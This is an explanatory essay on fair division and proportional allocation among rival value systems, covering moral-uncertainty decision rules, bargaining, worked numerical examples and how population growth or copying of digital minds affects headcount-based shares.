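# Fair division and proportional allocation of resources among rival value systems

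## What is divided, and among whom

Fair division is the problem of splitting something among parties who value its parts differently, so that each gets what it is due. Textbook cases involve heirs dividing an estate or partners winding up a firm. The parties can also be value systems ("views" for short), which are rankings of how resources could be used and may be held by a person or a community. The resources can then include everything that humanity's successors could reach in space. A single person can face the same problem if she has money to give away and does not know which moral view is right.

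People already disagree about how to use the Solar System, a small part of the universe. *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* (2019) proposes keeping seven-eighths of it as wilderness, leaving one-eighth available for mining, building and settlement. It defines wilderness, in line with the US Wilderness Act of 1964, as areas with limited human impact. *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?* (2025) reviews stricter proposals, which would protect extraterrestrial sites from any terrestrial influence, including robotic probes, and contrasts this conservationist outlook with a constructivist one.

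A mediator who promises conservationists and builders a fair part of the Solar System each must first decide how to measure the parts. By mass, the builders' one-eighth could be a slice of the Sun, which holds more than 99 per cent of the total, and they would have nothing to build with. Counting bodies could leave them with a great many small rocks. The mediator must also decide which bodies go to whom, since the 2019 proposal does not reserve seven-eighths of every individual object, and a given moon may go wholly to one camp. The choice of moon matters because conservationists see a special connection between life and the bodies that harbour it. If the builders mostly want metal from dead asteroids, both camps can be nearly content, but if both want Mars, no fraction will satisfy them. The mediator also needs to explain why one camp should get seven times as much as the other.

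*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, imagines a society in which most people have fairly ordinary ethical views and a smaller group are total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing. The majority turns the Milky Way into its idea of a utopia, and the utilitarians take all the other galaxies within reach. The split is extremely unequal in number of galaxies, yet each group gets a future that is, by its own values, close to the best it could have had. The fairness of a division therefore depends on how much each recipient values its own share.

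### One problem, two settings

Forethought's two groups are communities with different values, while the other setting involves only one person. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) describe Jane, who intends to give away her fortune and cannot decide between two moral theories. One theory implies that she should pay for deworming pills for distant children, and the other that she should support local soup kitchens. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, use their title phrase for this kind of problem, since Jane could know everything about what her money would do and still not know what she ought to do with it. They describe this uncertainty with credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1, though they add that the exact values don't matter. Jane might have credence 0.6 in the theory that favours deworming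 and 0.4 in the other.

Formally, the two settings are the same, each with a set of options and a list of views. Each view *i* has a utility function *u*ᵢ, which assigns a number to every option, and a weight *w*ᵢ. The weights add up to 1. A rule takes all the functions and weights and returns a choice. Among communities, *w*ᵢ is the fraction community *i* has a right to; for Jane, it is her credence in theory *i*. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) states this correspondence as a definition, in which actions replace social alternatives, theories replace individuals, and a theory's evaluation of an action replaces an individual's welfare.

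MacAskill and colleagues are drawn to the analogy because social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, has a well-developed literature from which Jane might borrow. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) extend the analogy to an imagined parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to the decision-maker's credence in it.

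Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* also gives a less formal reason to take the likeness seriously, which is that both problems arise from scarcity. Lloyd's example is an investment banker who plans to give away most of her earnings and has 60 per cent credence in a theory that favours global health and 40 per cent in one that favours future generations. If her money were unlimited, she could fund both causes until neither had any use for more, and she would lose nothing by being uncertain. Lloyd makes the same point with a surgeon who could kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. If the surgeon had all the organs she needed, her utilitarian and rights-based views would stop disagreeing, because neither would favour the killing.

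Lloyd grants that scarcity does not explain every conflict. Sometimes one theory requires an act that another forbids, and no amount of extra resources would let a person satisfy both. Kaczmarek and colleagues point out that nobody can push a man half-way in front of a trolley to honour a credence of one-half. The analogy with dividing an estate therefore works best when the disputed resource can be divided, as money and galaxies can.

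It is weaker in other places, most seriously because people have claims and theories do not. A community that gets nothing while its neighbours take whole galaxies has a complaint, and its members can make it. If Jane spends everything on deworming, she may be making a mistake, but she has not wronged the soup-kitchen theory. (Whether she has wronged the hungry people in her town is a separate question, and they would be there whatever her credences.) An argument for dividing that rests on fairness to the parties therefore does not directly apply to Jane. She needs some other reason, such as the thought that compromise is a sensible response to doubt.

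Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, in *A bargaining theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat a morally uncertain agent as if parts of her, each holding a different theory, were bargaining with one another. But they call this talk "only metaphorical", in a passage that Lloyd quotes, and they see no obvious fact about what would happen if the parts failed to agree. When communities fail to agree, by contrast, they fight, go their separate ways, or live with things as they are. Anyone who applies a bargaining method to Jane has to invent an equivalent outcome for disagreement.

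The weights also come from different sources. MacAskill and colleagues regard this as easy to fix by weighting each theory by its credence, as some assemblies give larger members more votes. The arithmetic works, but a good argument should change a person's credence in a theory, while a community does not lose part of its entitlement by losing an argument. This difference has practical effects. MacAskill and colleagues require that when a person becomes more confident in a theory, the decision should not get worse according to that theory. The methods voting theorists regard most highly, which always elect an option that beats every rival head to head, all violate this requirement in some cases. These methods rarely have to handle an electorate of changing size, but Jane's electorate changes whenever a persuasive book shifts her credences.

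A community can exaggerate how much it wants a region in order to get more of it, so a good procedure for communities has to account for lying. Jane knows what her theories imply, so she has no reason to prefer a procedure because it is hard to cheat.

MacAskill and colleagues consider a difference in information more important than the weights. Social choice theorists generally assume that everyone's preferences come in the same form, but moral theories provide different kinds of information. A utilitarian can say how much worse one outcome is than another. Kant's ethics, as MacAskill and colleagues read it, ranks murder as worse than lying and lying as worse than failing to help someone in need, but offers no sense in which one of these gaps is larger than the other. A person with some credence in both theories therefore has to combine measurements with a bare ranking.

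### Shares, scales and gains

Most of the procedures for dividing resources need more than a ranking. They need each view's utilities to form an interval scale, on which ratios of differences are meaningful but the zero and the unit are arbitrary. Temperature is the standard example. The rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the rise from 20 to 30, and the two rises are also equal in Fahrenheit, where the readings are 50, 68 and 86. But 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10, since the ratio between the two readings changes in Fahrenheit. In symbols, if *u* represents a view on an interval scale, then so does *ku* + *c* for any positive number *k* and any number *c*. The holder of such a view can say that moving from A to B matters twice as much as moving from C to D, but the scale does not determine how her units compare with those of a rival view.

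A share, or entitlement, is the fraction of the resources, or of the say over them, that a view has before any trading. The one-eighth of the Solar System left to the builders is a share. If Jane decides to split her fortune according to her credences, the 60 per cent that goes to the view in which she has a credence of 0.6 is also a share. Parties who trade can end up with portions very different from their shares.

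The parties have a reason to trade when a Pareto improvement is possible, meaning a change that is better for at least one party and worse for none, as each judges by its own values. In an example from Forethought, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, so Bob starts recycling on condition that Annie stops littering, and both think the world has improved.

The room for such deals depends partly on how value grows with resources. A view is linear if each further unit adds the same value. Someone who thinks 2,000 years of bliss is exactly twice as good as 1,000 has a linear view of bliss. A view is diminishing if later units add less, as a second house adds less to most people's lives than the first did. If a view's value is the square root of the fraction of resources it receives, a quarter of all resources gives it half of its maximum value, while a linear view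 would get only a quarter. The majority in Forethought's story can be happy with one galaxy because their view is steeply diminishing. People with linear views have much less to offer each other when they want different things from the same matter.

### Three views and two regions

A small numerical example lets readers compare procedures on the same facts. Three groups with different values must divide two regions. Near is the Solar System and its surroundings, and Far is everything farther out that spacecraft could still reach. The Expansion group wants to settle and build as widely as possible. The Home group cares most about the places where people already live or soon could, and the Preservation group wants to keep its share as it is. Each group divides 100 points between the two regions according to how much it values them.

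| View | Share | Points for Near | Points for Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion | 50% | 10 | 90 |
| Home | 30% | 80 | 20 |
| Preservation | 20% | 40 | 60 |

The table can describe three communities with these entitlements, each holding one view, or a foundation director whose credences in the three views are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

Two assumptions keep the arithmetic easy. First, all three views are linear within a region, so a tenth of a region is worth a tenth of its points to any view. Second, each view counts only what it receives itself. The second assumption is strong. Real conservationists would care about a strip mine on the next moon even if that moon belonged to someone else, so the Preservation view in the table is milder than theirs. Jane's case comes closer to satisfying the assumption because, as Kaczmarek and colleagues note, soup kitchens neither help nor hinder deworming.

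The simplest division splits both regions, Near and Far, among the three views in the proportions 50, 30 and 20, so Expansion gets half of each.

| View | Value from Near | Value from Far | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Home | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Preservation | 8 | 12 | 20 |

Each view ends up with exactly its share of the total, by its own valuation. This would be true whatever points were in the table, because a party that takes 30 per cent of every region takes 30 per cent of whatever it values. The method requires no information about anyone's values, so nobody can gain by misreporting them. But because it ignores those values, it also wastes a good deal. Half of Near goes to Expansion, which places only a tenth of its points there, while Home places four-fifths of its points there.

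Each view's scale runs from 0, for receiving nothing, to 100, for receiving everything, and the table gives no rate for converting one view's points into another's. The totals therefore do not show that Expansion's supporters are better satisfied than Home's in absolute terms.

Anyone acting on these numbers would first have to decide whether to divide the regions at all, since the obvious alternative is to give both to Expansion, the view with the most support. If they chose to divide, they would need to set the shares. The example stipulates 50, 30 and 20, but a headcount, a register of wealth and a person's credences could each produce different figures. They would also have to choose a procedure. Cake-cutting is one family of procedures, which mathematicians have studied since the 1940s, but the parties could also trade, vote or bargain. Some procedures add the points of different views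 together, which requires deciding beforehand how many of Home's points are worth one of Expansion's.

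## Giving each view a share or backing one

A person who controls both regions could give them both to Expansion, the view with the most support, instead of dividing them. When the views are moral theories and the weights are her own credences, philosophers call this rule My Favourite Theory, under which she acts only on the theory in which she has the highest credence. MacAskill and colleagues quote a 1996 paper by Edward Gracely, who thought a person unsure about ethics should work out which theory is most likely to be right and follow it. A foundation director with credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would give everything to Expansion. Jane, who has 60 per cent credence in the theory that favours deworming, would give the soup kitchens nothing.

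Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, points out that many people already live this way, calling themselves Kantians, libertarians or utilitarians and trying to act accordingly. The rule also requires very little information, because the director consults only one view and never has to compare its units of value with those of another.

### Counting theories

If someone follows only the theory she finds most probable, her choice can depend on how she counts theories. Newberry and Ord imagine someone who is 90 per cent sure that some form of utilitarianism is true and gives the other 10 per cent to ethical egoism, on which people ought to do whatever is best for themselves. If she divides the 90 per cent equally among ten versions of utilitarianism, each gets 9 per cent, and egoism becomes the most probable single theory. The rule can then require an act that she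 is 90 per cent sure is wrong.

The same thing can happen in the three-view example. Suppose the director notices that Expansion is two views, one that favours settling planets and one that favours building habitats in open space, with credence 0.25 in each. Home, at 0.3, now receives both regions, although the case for expanding is as strong as before. Proportional division avoids this problem because the two halves of Expansion would still receive 50 per cent between them.

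Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defended My Favourite Theory in 2014, replied with a rule for counting theories. Two theories are versions of the same theory if and only if you are certain that you will never face a situation in which they prescribe different things. Ten versions of utilitarianism that differ only in formulation then count as one theory, with a combined credence of 90 per cent. Gustafsson and Torpman also revised how My Favourite Theory handles ties. Without the revision, it would permit someone split evenly between a pro-choice view and a radical pro-life view to sabotage an abortion clinic on Wednesday and punish himself for it on Thursday.

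MacAskill and colleagues think the counting rule makes matters worse. Their character Tracy is 98 per cent confident in prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off, but she does not know how much extra weight. She gives 1 per cent credence to each of 98 versions, which count as different theories because they could disagree in some rare future case. She gives the remaining 2 per cent to utilitarianism. When she must choose between a larger total benefit and a slightly smaller one that people share more equally, all 98 versions favour the more equal option. Under My Favourite Theory, however, she must follow utilitarianism, because it has the highest credence of any single theory.

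Gustafsson answers that the objection must rest on one of two assumptions. One is that Tracy should do whatever is most likely to be right, which is a rival rule with faults of its own. The other is that the prioritarian versions obviously belong together, in which case there is a natural way to group theories and My Favourite Theory can use it. The dilemma is neat, but Tracy still needs to know what the natural grouping is.

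Under the rival rule, My Favourite Option, a person should choose the option that she thinks is most likely to be permissible. This rule gives Tracy the answer she would expect, and that answer doesn't depend on how finely she divides her theories. It can also differ from My Favourite Theory in everyday cases. Newberry and Ord describe Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40 per cent credence in a view on which only human welfare counts, which favours the pie because she would enjoy it most. She has 30 per cent credence in a view on which pigs count but clams do not, which favours the linguine, and 10 per cent in a view on which all animals count, which favours the curry. The remaining 20 per cent is in a view that forbids pork but allows either of the other dishes. Kira should choose the pie under My Favourite Theory, but the linguine under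 My Favourite Option, because it has a 50 per cent chance of being permissible.

Neither rule usually lets Jane split her money. Kaczmarek and colleagues stipulate that she is sure giving to anything but the best cause is wrong, so a split is wrong on either of her theories and has zero chance of being permissible. Other choices with the same structure show that this argument is not decisive. They cite a well-known puzzle in which 100 miners are trapped in one of two shafts, and the rescuer has no idea which. If she blocks the right shaft, all 100 live, and if she blocks the wrong one, all 100 drown. If she blocks neither, 10 die. She should plainly block neither, even though that is certain not to be the best act.

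By 2022 Gustafsson had given up My Favourite Theory because of cases like the following. A person has credence 0.5 in each of two theories, A and B. She is about to read a paper with a strong argument for one of them, though she does not know which, and reading it will raise her credence in that theory to 0.6. She will then choose between a safe option, worth 4 on both theories, and a risky one, worth 5 on the theory she then favours and 1 on the other. My Favourite Theory selects the risky option whichever theory the paper supports, because that option is worth more on the theory she favours.

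Before she reads the argument, if A is true, there is a 0.6 chance that it will favour A, so her plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. Playing safe each time is worth 4. The sums are the same if B is true. She can therefore be certain in advance that her rule commits her to a plan that is worse in expectation on every theory she takes seriously. Each sum uses the values of only one theory, so the comparison doesn't require a rate of exchange between them. My Favourite Option fails in the same way.

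The result also affects people who split their resources. Suppose our reader could put 60 per cent of her resources into the risky option and 40 per cent into the safe one, in line with her new credences, and that value grows in proportion to resources. Her expected value on either theory would be 3.64, which is more than the 3.4 from the risky option alone but less than the 4 from the safe one.

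### Weighing the stakes

The safe option looks attractive because much more is at stake for one theory than for the other. Maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) accounts for this difference. Choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for an option according to a theory, and MEC selects the option with the highest average choiceworthiness, weighted by credence in each theory. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, the risky option scores 3.4 and the safe one 4, so MEC selects the safe one both beforehand and at the moment of choice. In Kira's restaurant, Newberry and Ord expect MEC to favour the curry, since a slightly duller dinner is a small loss compared with the wrongs that the other dishes risk.

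MacAskill and colleagues defend MEC by analogy with ordinary uncertainty about facts, which the standard theory handles with expected values. They argue that the analogy holds even though moral truths are not matters of chance, because expected values also apply to fixed facts such as the digits of π. Someone who has not worked out the thousandth digit should be willing to pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is a 7. Their second example is a woman who is sure that she must not eat persons but unsure whether chickens are persons. She cannot tell whether her doubt is about the inner life of chickens or the meaning of personhood. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, she might have to put a lot of effort into finding out which kind she had before deciding whether to eat chicken.

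MEC needs the theories' values to be on a common scale, which many philosophers doubt is available. It can also let a theory with a tiny credence and enormous stakes determine the decision. If we assume a common scale for now, what should Jane do with her fortune under MEC?

Kaczmarek and colleagues call her case Torn Up and put numbers on it. On the theory in which she has 60 per cent credence, a dollar for deworming is worth five times as much as a dollar for soup kitchens. On the other theory the ratio is reversed. If she gives *d* per cent of her money to deworming, her donations are worth

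5*d* + (100 − *d*) = 100 + 4*d* on the first theory, and

*d* + 5(100 − *d*) = 500 − 4*d* on the second.

The expected choiceworthiness is 0.6(100 + 4*d*) + 0.4(500 − 4*d*) = 260 + 0.8*d*.

| Share to deworming | Value if the first theory is true | Value if the second is true | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 500 | 260 |
| 50% | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 60% | 340 | 260 | 308 |
| 100% | 500 | 100 | 340 |

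Every percentage point that Jane moves to deworming adds 0.8, no matter how many she has already moved, so she should move them all. The proportional split gives 308, which is better than an even split but well below the maximum.

My Favourite Theory gives the same answer here, but the agreement is fragile. If the stakes were twice as high on the second theory, the expected value would be 460 − 0.8*d*, and maximising it would send all the money to soup kitchens. The answer also flips if Jane's credence in the first theory falls from 51 to 49 per cent. This sensitivity is less absurd than it looks, because a mistake near the tipping point loses little expected value. At 51 per cent, giving everything to deworming has an expected value of 304, compared with 296 for soup kitchens.

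With more than one kind of resource, MEC can give different resources to different views. Suppose, in the three-view example, that a point is worth the same on every view, though the table of points does not establish this. Multiplying each view's points for Near by its credence gives 5 for Expansion, 24 for Home and 8 for Preservation. For Far, the products are 45, 6 and 12. MEC therefore gives all of Near to Home and all of Far to Expansion. By their own valuations, Home gets 80 points and Expansion gets 90, while Preservation gets nothing despite its 20 per cent credence. When all the views are linear, MEC divides a region only to break a tie.

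### How diminishing returns produce a split

Kaczmarek and colleagues object to MEC for all these reasons. They find it intuitive that Jane should split 60/40, and say MEC permits this only by coincidence, or where returns "diminish at exactly the right rate". A short derivation gives the rate.

Suppose that each view values only the fraction of the resources that goes to its own cause, *x*ᵢ for view *i*, and that all the views value their fractions by the same function *u*. MEC then maximises the sum of *p*ᵢ*u*(*x*ᵢ), where *p*ᵢ is the credence in view *i* and the fractions add up to 1. At the best division nobody can gain by moving a little money from one cause to another, so the last unit must add the same expected value everywhere:

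*p*ᵢ*u*′(*x*ᵢ) = λ for every view *i*,

where *u*′ is the value of one more unit and λ is a constant. If *u* is the logarithm, one more unit is worth 1/*x*ᵢ, so *p*ᵢ/*x*ᵢ = λ. Because the credences and the fractions each add up to 1, λ must be 1, and *x*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ. With logarithmic value, MEC recommends a division in exact proportion to credence.

The logarithm belongs to a family of functions that economists label by their constant relative risk aversion, *g*. Here *u*′(*x*) = *x*^(−*g*), so when a cause's resources grow by 1 per cent, the value of the next unit falls by about *g* per cent. At *g* = 0 value is linear, at *g* = 0.5 it follows the square root, and at *g* = 1 it is logarithmic. The same condition makes each view's fraction proportional to *p*ᵢ^(1/*g*). The table gives the results for Jane, and for the three views if they were dividing a single uniform stock.

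| *g* | Jane, credences 60/40 | Expansion / Home / Preservation, credences 50/30/20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.3 / 1.7 | 99.4 / 0.6 / 0.0 |
| 0.5 | 69.2 / 30.8 | 65.8 / 23.7 / 10.5 |
| 1 | 60 / 40 | 50 / 30 / 20 |
| 2 | 55.1 / 44.9 | 41.5 / 32.2 / 26.3 |
| 10 | 51.0 / 49.0 | 34.9 / 33.2 / 31.9 |

If returns diminish slowly, the leading view gets nearly everything, and if they diminish very fast, every view gets about the same share, however little credence it has. Between these extremes, logarithmic returns make shares exactly proportional to credence, but only if the views have equal stakes. If the stakes of Jane's second theory double and returns stay logarithmic, the 60/40 split becomes 43/57.

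Diminishing returns do little to justify splitting by a small donor, because other people give too. Suppose that deworming and soup kitchens each already receive 10 million dollars, that Jane has 1 million, and that value is logarithmic in the total each cause receives. Under MEC, the ideal split of the combined 21 million gives 60 per cent, or 12.6 million, to deworming. Jane can only raise deworming's total to 11 million, so she gives it everything. In another of their cases, Kaczmarek and colleagues treat value as linear because Jane's wealth is small compared with what the world spends on such causes. Diminishing returns matter much more to someone who is dividing the entire stock of resources.

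### A sure share or a chance of the whole

Communities that disagree face a similar choice between settling for shares and taking their chances on winning outright when one of them could end up with everything. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines deep ecologists, who want to keep ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to end suffering in the wild even if most habitats disappear. Each side has an even chance of gaining control of the future. Winning is worth 100 to either side and losing is worth 0, so fighting on has an expected value of 50 for both.

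They could make a deal instead. The welfarists might eliminate 60 per cent of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that no larger animal depends on. They would keep some copies of everything for diversity. If each side rates the result at 60, both prefer it to the fight. On a graph with one side's value on each axis, the possible lotteries lie on a straight line between the two total victories. Tomasik expects the possible deals to lie on a curve that bulges outward from that line whenever the two sets of values are not exact opposites.

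How far it bulges depends partly on how value grows with the share received. In the three-view example, a view whose value grows linearly gains nothing from a proportional share of both regions compared with a proportional chance of everything. Home values 30 per cent of everything at 30 points, and a 30 per cent chance of everything is also worth 30. If value followed the square root of the fraction received, a sure share would be worth 55 to Home, 45 to Preservation and 71 to Expansion, while the lottery would still be worth 30, 20 and 50. Preservation, the smallest party, would gain the most relative to the value of its lottery.

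Linear views can still do better by trading than by lottery if they value different things. If Home trades its 30 per cent of Far for Expansion's half of Near, Expansion goes from 50 points to 72 and Home from 30 to 64, while Preservation stays at 20.

Some agents would rather gamble on getting everything than take a guaranteed share. Tomasik gives the example of an agent who thinks that the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. Half of the available matter *M* is worth *M*²/4 to this agent, while an even chance of getting all of it is worth *M*²/2. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare. If fighting over the resources would itself cause losses, even parties who value resources linearly have a reason to settle. Two evenly matched bull seals competing for a harem of 100 cows would do better to take 50 each and avoid injury.

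When there is nothing to divide, a lottery may come closest to giving each view a share. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider giving each theory a chance of deciding equal to one's credence in it. A person with 10 per cent credence in a theory that requires pushing a man in front of a trolley would have a 10 per cent chance of pushing him. One of the three co-authors finds this plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive.

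### Splitting when value is linear

If both of Jane's theories are linear and she has no one to fight, she needs another reason to split. Risk aversion is an obvious candidate, since giving everything to deworming means a 40 per cent chance of getting only 100 when she could have had 500. MacAskill and colleagues are open to a risk-weighted form of MEC, modelled on Lara Buchak's work on decision theory, if risk weighting turns out to be the right way to handle uncertainty about facts.

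An agent of Buchak's kind starts from an option's worst possible result, then adds the possible improvement multiplied by a weight that can be smaller than its probability. If the weight is the square of the probability, a 0.6 chance counts as 0.36. Giving everything to deworming then scores 100 + 0.36 × 400 = 244, and the 60/40 split scores 260 + 0.36 × 80 = 288.8. An even split scores 300, the maximum, and remains best for any credence between 0.3 and 0.7. Risk aversion therefore gives Jane a reason to divide her money, but the division it recommends barely depends on her credences. If her aversion is milder, so that a 0.6 chance counts for more than one-half, she is back to giving everything to deworming.

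Hedging has a similar appeal. MacAskill and colleagues describe Rebecca, who cannot decide whether a good life consists in pleasure or in self-realisation. She could live for one or the other, or take a middle path that gives her almost the full amount of both, missing only one cocktail on the beach and one morning of contemplation. The middle path is clearly right for her, and is also the right choice under MEC, because it gives up so little on either theory. Jane has no such option. Her even split is worth 300 on each theory, midway between 500 and 100. A hedge like that lowers the variance of the outcome without raising its average on either theory, so its appeal again comes from risk aversion.

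The remaining consideration is fairness. Theories, unlike communities, cannot be wronged, so it is hard to argue that a theory with 40 per cent of Jane's credence is due 40 per cent of her money. Kaczmarek and colleagues offer a version of the argument that does not depend on theories having claims. They suggest that in moral matters it seems better to look for a good compromise than for a good gamble. This is an intuition about how to decide, and people who favour MEC may not share it.

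Giving each theory its own share does not always produce a compromise, either. In another case from Kaczmarek and colleagues, Jane is torn equally between total utilitarianism, on which she should fund a fertility programme, and anti-natalism, on which she should fund contraception. If she splits her savings equally, one half leads to extra births and the other half prevents as many, so on both theories the result is equivalent to doing nothing. Funding malaria nets is neither theory's first choice, but it is better than the split on both. Kaczmarek and colleagues assign the nets a value of 3 on each theory and the split a value of 0. At equal credences, MEC also selects the nets, because the gains and losses from births cancel in the average. Kaczmarek and colleagues accept that a proportional split can fail in this way, and their own proposal, a moral marketplace, uses it only as the starting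 point for trade.

Communities have a claim to fairness. A lottery weighted by entitlement may treat the three groups fairly before the draw, and if their values are linear, none of them has a selfish reason to refuse it. But if Expansion wins, the members of Home are left with nothing, as are their descendants, who never agreed to the draw. Guaranteeing Home 30 per cent of each region would prevent this without lowering the expected value for any group.

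## Setting the size of each share

Home's members could justify their stipulated 30 per cent share by how many they are, how much wealth they have or how much credence their view deserves, and they can change some of these facts.

One rule gives every view the same share, regardless of such facts. It appeals most when the number of adherents seems irrelevant, as with an old religion that has few followers left. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, want a broad range of values, including religious ones, to have some influence on the future. In the three-view example, each view would get a third. But suppose half of Home's members find that they care mainly about Earth and the other half mainly about Mars, so they register as two views. Each of the four views now gets 25 per cent, and Home's people control half of the resources, although nobody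 has joined them.

Counting theories caused similar trouble for My Favourite Theory, but a person gains nothing by miscounting her own theories. Communities can gain from a miscount, so they would need a judge they all trust to decide which views are really distinct. A minimum membership would stop the most frivolous splits, but enforcing it would require counting each community's members.

### Counting people

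If the claims belong to people, a view's share is the sum of its holders' shares. Mazor (2022), in *On environmental justice, Part II*, names Thomas Paine, Hillel Steiner and Ronald Dworkin among the defenders of an equal division of the natural world. He defines equal division as giving each claimant an equal share and avoiding waste, and he judges both equality and waste without comparing how well off the claimants are or how much good the resources would do them. In his simplest case, Adam and Ben divide 200 units of manna, a uniform substance that they can turn into anything else. Each gets 100, even if Adam is worse off than Ben or values manna more. Avoiding these comparisons suits rival value systems, because there is no agreed rate for converting one view's points into another's.

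Planets differ from one another, and supporters of equal division disagree about what makes two different portions equal. Many economists use the envy-free standard, under which portions are equal if nobody would rather have someone else's. Steiner uses market value. Suppose a member of Home receives a crater on the Moon, a member of Expansion receives a distant star, and neither would swap. Their portions are equal by the envy-free standard, but if other buyers would pay ten times as much for the star, the portions are very unequal by Steiner's.

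Mazor proposes dividing property rights instead of pieces of land. For example, heirs who are happy to share a holiday home can each receive a right to use it and a right to stop the others from wrecking it. Similarly, a conservationist's share of the Solar System could include a right to keep a certain moon unmined, no matter who else visits it.

Mazor developed the idea to explain why, in his view, a good theory of environmental justice should forbid even a poor generation to mine the Grand Canyon but let it mine an unremarkable small canyon. Equal rights for present and future people partly explain the difference, because future people would value an unmined Grand Canyon far more than an unmined small one. But strict equality would sometimes protect the small canyon too, so Mazor's defence of headcount allows departures from equal shares to relieve disadvantage.

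Counting future people requires guessing how many there will be and what they will want. Mazor replies that executors already make such guesses when they divide estates among heirs too young to have settled tastes, and sometimes among grandchildren who may never be born. He grants that the natural world is a vastly harder case. It also differs from an estate because the number of future people depends on how their predecessors use the resources, and this affects the three views. Expansion's members plan to fill the Far region with people, who would probably grow up sharing their values. If every future person entitles a group to another share, Expansion can justify a larger portion today by promising to use it to create claimants.

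### Copying

Home can do the same on a smaller scale. Suppose Expansion has 50 members, Home has 30 and the third group has 20. If Home doubles to 60, the total rises to 130 and Home's share grows from 30% to about 46%. Without persuading anyone, Home overtakes Expansion, whose share falls from 50% to about 38%. The third group's share falls from 20% to about 15%.

The incentive is easy to calculate. If a view has *n* of the *N* people, so that its share is *s* = *n*/*N*, one more member raises its share by

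(*n* + 1)/(*N* + 1) − *n*/*N* = (*N* − *n*)/(*N*(*N* + 1)),

which is close to (1 − *s*)/*N* when *N* is large. An extra member of Home therefore brings the group about 70 per cent of one person's share, all of it at the other groups' expense. For Preservation, the smallest group, the figure is 80 per cent. Adding members pays as long as each one costs less than that. If all three groups double, the shares return to 50/30/20 and every person has half as much as before. The race ends only when a person's share is worth little more than the cost of producing another claimant.

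Raising human children is slow and expensive enough to make this a minor worry. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider minds that run as software and may be conscious. With enough hardware, such a mind could be as easy to copy as any other program, and its copies could outnumber humanity within a fraction of a human lifetime. If every human and digital mind received an equal basic income, the payment would fall below what a human needs to survive, towards the cost of running a program. Paying according to benefit would not help humans either, since the money that buys a human a day of life might buy a digital mind a year. The copies would also control taxation and property law under majority rule. Shulman and Bostrom add that when someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society has to regulate their creation or give up one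 person, one vote.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* argues that the original paper conflates a single mind with an unusually strong claim and many minds whose combined claim is strong. The distinction matters for setting shares because dividing by headcount gives no extra weight to one mind that gets a thousand times more wellbeing than a human from the same resources, but it doesn't limit the combined share of a thousand ordinary minds.

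Shulman and Bostrom suggest limits that people might accept for themselves. If humans could produce a baby every few minutes, governments would probably ration births by permit or make parents post a bond to cover the child's needs. If humans could duplicate themselves, constitutions might require the original to share one vote with the copies. They argue that applying the same limits to digital minds need not be prejudice, because the limits depend on the ability to copy rather than on what the mind runs on.

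Vote-sharing in effect ties each share to a lineage. If a member of Home makes nine copies, Home's total doesn't change, and the ten of them live on one person's portion. In a discussion under *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, a 2026 essay on who should own space, the essayist proposes something similar, counting all the clones of an entity as that entity. Ordinary children are a harder case because they are plainly separate people. A child with nine siblings would inherit a tenth of what an only child gets, through no choice of her own. A copy that has spent a thousand years apart from its original might reasonably make the same complaint.

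The groups could instead fix the count on a chosen date, so Home's later growth would not affect the division. This is simple to administer, but everyone born after that date depends on gifts or inheritance. If the organisers announce the date in advance, each group also has a reason to grow quickly before then.

All these remedies assume that persons can be counted. *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* objects that Bostrom and Shulman adapt the spirit of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to a world in which its basic categories will no longer apply. If minds can split, merge and run at a thousand times human speed, a census may have no correct answer. Counting persons as of a date before such minds exist avoids this problem but excludes those minds.

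### Who can hold a claim

Bostrom and Shulman find it very plausible that past generations should get some consideration, such as more than 1 per cent of humanity's allocation. Carrying out the wishes of the dead arguably benefits them. Bostrom and Shulman also think it possible that the dead should count equally with everyone else. In that case, most of humanity's portion would go to carrying out the wishes of the dead, who greatly outnumber the living.

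They say only that nonhuman animals should also be helped. An animal can gain or lose from what people do with a planet, but it can't rank the possible uses. It therefore needs either a guardian who holds a share for it or people whose own views give weight to its welfare. Relying on such people is risky. Forethought points out that many mistreated groups improved their position by protesting and striking, but the roughly 200 million chickens that people slaughter each day can't do either. Designers might also build digital minds that never complain about their treatment.

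Shulman and Bostrom base a digital mind's claim on what it can do and experience. In their view, two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever their material or origin. But equal status does not settle how much each should receive or how much say each should have. If a company chooses a mind's values before switching it on, a share for that mind could become an extra share for the company. Guaranteeing the mind a portion for its welfare would create less incentive to build loyal minds than giving it a free vote over distant galaxies. Shulman and Bostrom also think some early AI systems may deserve compensation for restrictions developers place on them for public safety. Developers could preserve copies of these systems and compensate them later, when the danger has passed.

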